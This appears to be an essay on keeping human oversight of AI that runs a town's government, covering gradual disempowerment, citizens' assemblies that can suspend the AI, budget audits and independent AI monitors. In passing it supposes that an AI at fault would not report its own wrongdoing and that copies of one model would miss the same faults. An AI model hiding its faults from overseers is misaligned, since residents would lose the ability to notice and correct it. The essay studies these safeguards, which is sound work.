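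Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could eventually lose its influence over its own future, permanently, even if no AI plots to seize power. Each decision to replace people with AI can be sensible on its own, because the AI is cheaper or better, and anyone who refuses falls behind competitors who don't. They also think that losing influence in one area would make it harder to resist losing it in others. For example, companies that no longer need workers could spend their money lobbying for laws that suit them, and AI-made media could persuade people that the laws were fine.

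History gives this some support. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men and to many women in 1918, after a war that had needed almost everyone. Several states that fund themselves from oil, and so depend little on taxing their people, give them little say. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Pensioners are also a problem for the argument because they supply little labour and no soldiers, yet democratic governments treat them rather well because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners' votes count only because the institutions behind them still depend on working people. Nobody has seen what happens to elections in a country that needs nothing else from its voters, so I would not put much weight on Norway or the pensioners.

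The argument matters most for the fourth step. Residents might notice the brown water, understand the cause and protest in the square, and still find that nobody had to obey them. Education alone would not help them then. A single town is safer than a country here, because its residents can appeal to courts and a state government that people still run.

### Why the loss might not matter

People who are not worried about handing decisions to AI can reasonably reply that an AI able to govern a town could also teach its residents to govern. Residents would not need to keep up their skills for decades if they could relearn them in a few months. The AI could simulate fifty budgets, including snowstorms and factory closures, in the time a council takes to pass one, and residents could learn from mistakes that harm no one.

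Having the AI retrain residents would work well if the town simply changed its mind about AI rule, but less well if the AI had gone wrong, since residents would be relying on a faulty system to teach them how to replace it. They could avoid this by keeping a copy of an earlier version or using a tutor from another company. Timing is a harder problem, because retraining can begin only after somebody has noticed a fault and thinks residents could do something about it. Retraining therefore cannot supply the capacities needed for that first step.

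Another reply is that a few experts would be enough. A town doesn't need every resident to be able to read a budget, just as it doesn't need every resident to be a firefighter. This seems right for judging the fault and running the service, and training a few experts is much cheaper than educating everybody. It doesn't solve the problem of agreement, because a dozen auditors are too few to hold a mass protest. A small group is also easier to corrupt or ignore. IntelliNews reported that Albanian prosecutors have accused senior officials of the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group. The investigation continues, and Diella's own development is not among the suspect contracts.

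The last reply is that most voters already lack these abilities. Few people in any town could find a missing million dollars in its accounts. If the safeguard hardly exists, an AI can't do much to weaken it.

Officials are a safeguard as well as voters. In a government staffed by people, thousands of officials know the work from inside, and any of them can object, resign or talk to a journalist. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the Dutch tax office, wrote an internal memo arguing that the office had wronged a group of parents and ought to compensate them. Her superiors ignored it, but the memo became important evidence when it came to light in 2020, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. If AI did the office's work, there might be no official in a position to write such a memo. An honest AI might write one itself, perhaps more often than people do, but if the AI were at fault,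 nobody would.

The present weakness of voters therefore makes the handover more dangerous in one way. Residents can now rely on insiders to notice problems for them. A town that replaced those insiders with AI would need more from its residents while giving them less practice.

### Keeping some decisions

The simplest remedy is to hand over only some decisions. The town could leave the parks, the library and the street plan to residents and give the AI the rest. Residents would still make real decisions, which answers most of the by-product objection. These decisions should come up often and involve people who want different things, so that residents keep the habit of arguing with neighbours and accepting the result.

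What residents learn from the decisions reserved for them may not transfer, though. Someone who has spent ten years on the library committee will be good at running meetings but may not know how the town pays for its water pipes. Reserved decisions best protect the ability to reach agreement and organise. They do less to protect the ability to judge an AI system that handles other matters. Towns may also be tempted to reserve only decisions that don't matter. If residents only get to choose the colour of the benches, they will soon stop coming, with good reason.

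### Practising without AI

Airlines have faced a version of this problem for years. In 2013 the American aviation regulator reported that pilots were making more mistakes when flying by hand, and it encouraged airlines to let them practise manual flying more often. Pilots have a strong reason to take this practice seriously, because they will be on the plane if the autopilot fails.

Residents have a much weaker reason to put effort into drafting a budget that nobody will use. If Elster is right, they will turn up for the first year or two and just copy the previous year's figures.

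One solution is to make the practice count some of the time. Each year, a group of residents drawn by lot would write a budget without AI. The town would then hold a draw that gave their budget a one in ten chance of taking effect instead of the AI's. Because the residents could not know in advance which year would be real, they would have to treat every year as if it might be. Economists do the same in experiments when they pay participants for one decision picked at random, which generally gets people to take all their decisions fairly seriously.

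If the AI's budgets are worth 10 units more than human ones, as in the earlier example, using a human budget one year in ten loses about 1 unit. With the same invented numbers, the scheme would make up for that loss if it raised the chance of reclaiming by ten percentage points. The town would also see, about once a decade, that it could still survive on a budget written by its own people. I don't know of any government that has tried this, and a town that had just been through a bad human budget might well vote to abolish the draw.

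Auditing is a less risky form of practice. Since 2017, Colorado has audited its elections statewide by drawing paper ballots at random and comparing them with the machines' records. The town could similarly audit a random part of the AI's budget each year and let the auditors hold back the money until they were satisfied. This would train people to look for faults, which drafting does only indirectly. A good AI would leave very few faults to find, but planting some errors and telling the auditors about the practice would keep them looking.

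### Assemblies with a power to stop the system

Citizens' assemblies could give many residents a turn at this work. The German-speaking part of Belgium, which has fewer than 80,000 people, set up a permanent citizens' council in 2019. Its 24 members, drawn by lot, choose questions for larger assemblies of residents, and the regional parliament has to debate what those assemblies recommend.

Recommendations might not be enough for an AI-run town. An assembly that met every year with the power to renew the AI's mandate, change its instructions or suspend it would have something serious to decide, and its legal power would stay in use. To keep the annual vote from becoming a formality, the charter could make the mandate lapse unless the assembly votes to renew it. Officials would then have to prepare every year for a vote against renewal, including by keeping a plan for running the town without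 the AI.

An assembly of this kind could still depend on the AI for nearly everything it knew. It should probably hear from independent auditors and from residents who have complained, and spend some of its time working without the AI's own reports. Even so, members would be judging a system far better informed than they were, and after many good years most assemblies would presumably renew its mandate quickly.

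### AI that strengthens voters

Andrew Hall, a political economist, would counter AI's effects on democracy largely with AI. Hall's *Building Political Superintelligence* proposes tools that help citizens and their representatives understand what is going on and act on it. He thinks AI could make political understanding easier to obtain, as printing did for information. He cites research by James Snyder and David Strömberg as evidence that better-informed voters matter. They found that where US newspapers covered representatives more closely, voters knew more about them and the representatives worked harder.

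Hall would also give each citizen an AI delegate. It could watch council and school board meetings, point out decisions that affect its owner, file comments and suggest how to vote. He even imagines delegates making policy under human supervision. Because companies control the models, he wants binding rules on those companies, perhaps negotiated at something like a constitutional convention.

He reports problems from his own research. AI models advised left-wing voters in Japan to support the Communist Party, apparently because the models could read the party's website but very little from established newspapers. Agents that voted on shareholder proposals matched professional advisers quite well, but slightly rewording the proposals could reverse the agents' recommendations. When he had a group of agents govern themselves, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 and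 they accomplished almost nothing.

His proposal helps most with noticing problems. A resident's own AI could read every line of the budget each year and tell her that repairs on the north side had fallen by half. Civic education would not get 15,000 adults to read the budget that closely. The AI might also tell her which neighbours had the same problem, if they agreed to share it, and so help her see the pattern that González Pérez found by luck.

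This works only if the monitoring AI and the governing AI fail independently. Suppose each monitor has a 50 per cent chance of missing a fault. Five independent monitors would all miss it about 3 per cent of the time, but five copies of the same model would tend to miss it together, so all five would miss it about half the time. Hall raises a related worry when he asks what an agent would do if its owner told it to complain about the company that made it. A town that buys its governing AI from one company should at least make sure residents can get their monitors from another.

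The delegates' value as education is more doubtful, because Lazar and Manuali's objection applies to any delegate that files a resident's comments and tells her how to vote. A reminder about Thursday's hearing on the pipes might still bring her to her first meeting. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes a more promising use, from a chapter by Sharoff. People who don't know the usual vocabulary of public debate could use AI to turn their own experience into a clear argument. A man who knows only that his water is brown and his daughter has a rash could bring the assembly a case it would understand, and he would still have to stand up and answer questions about it.
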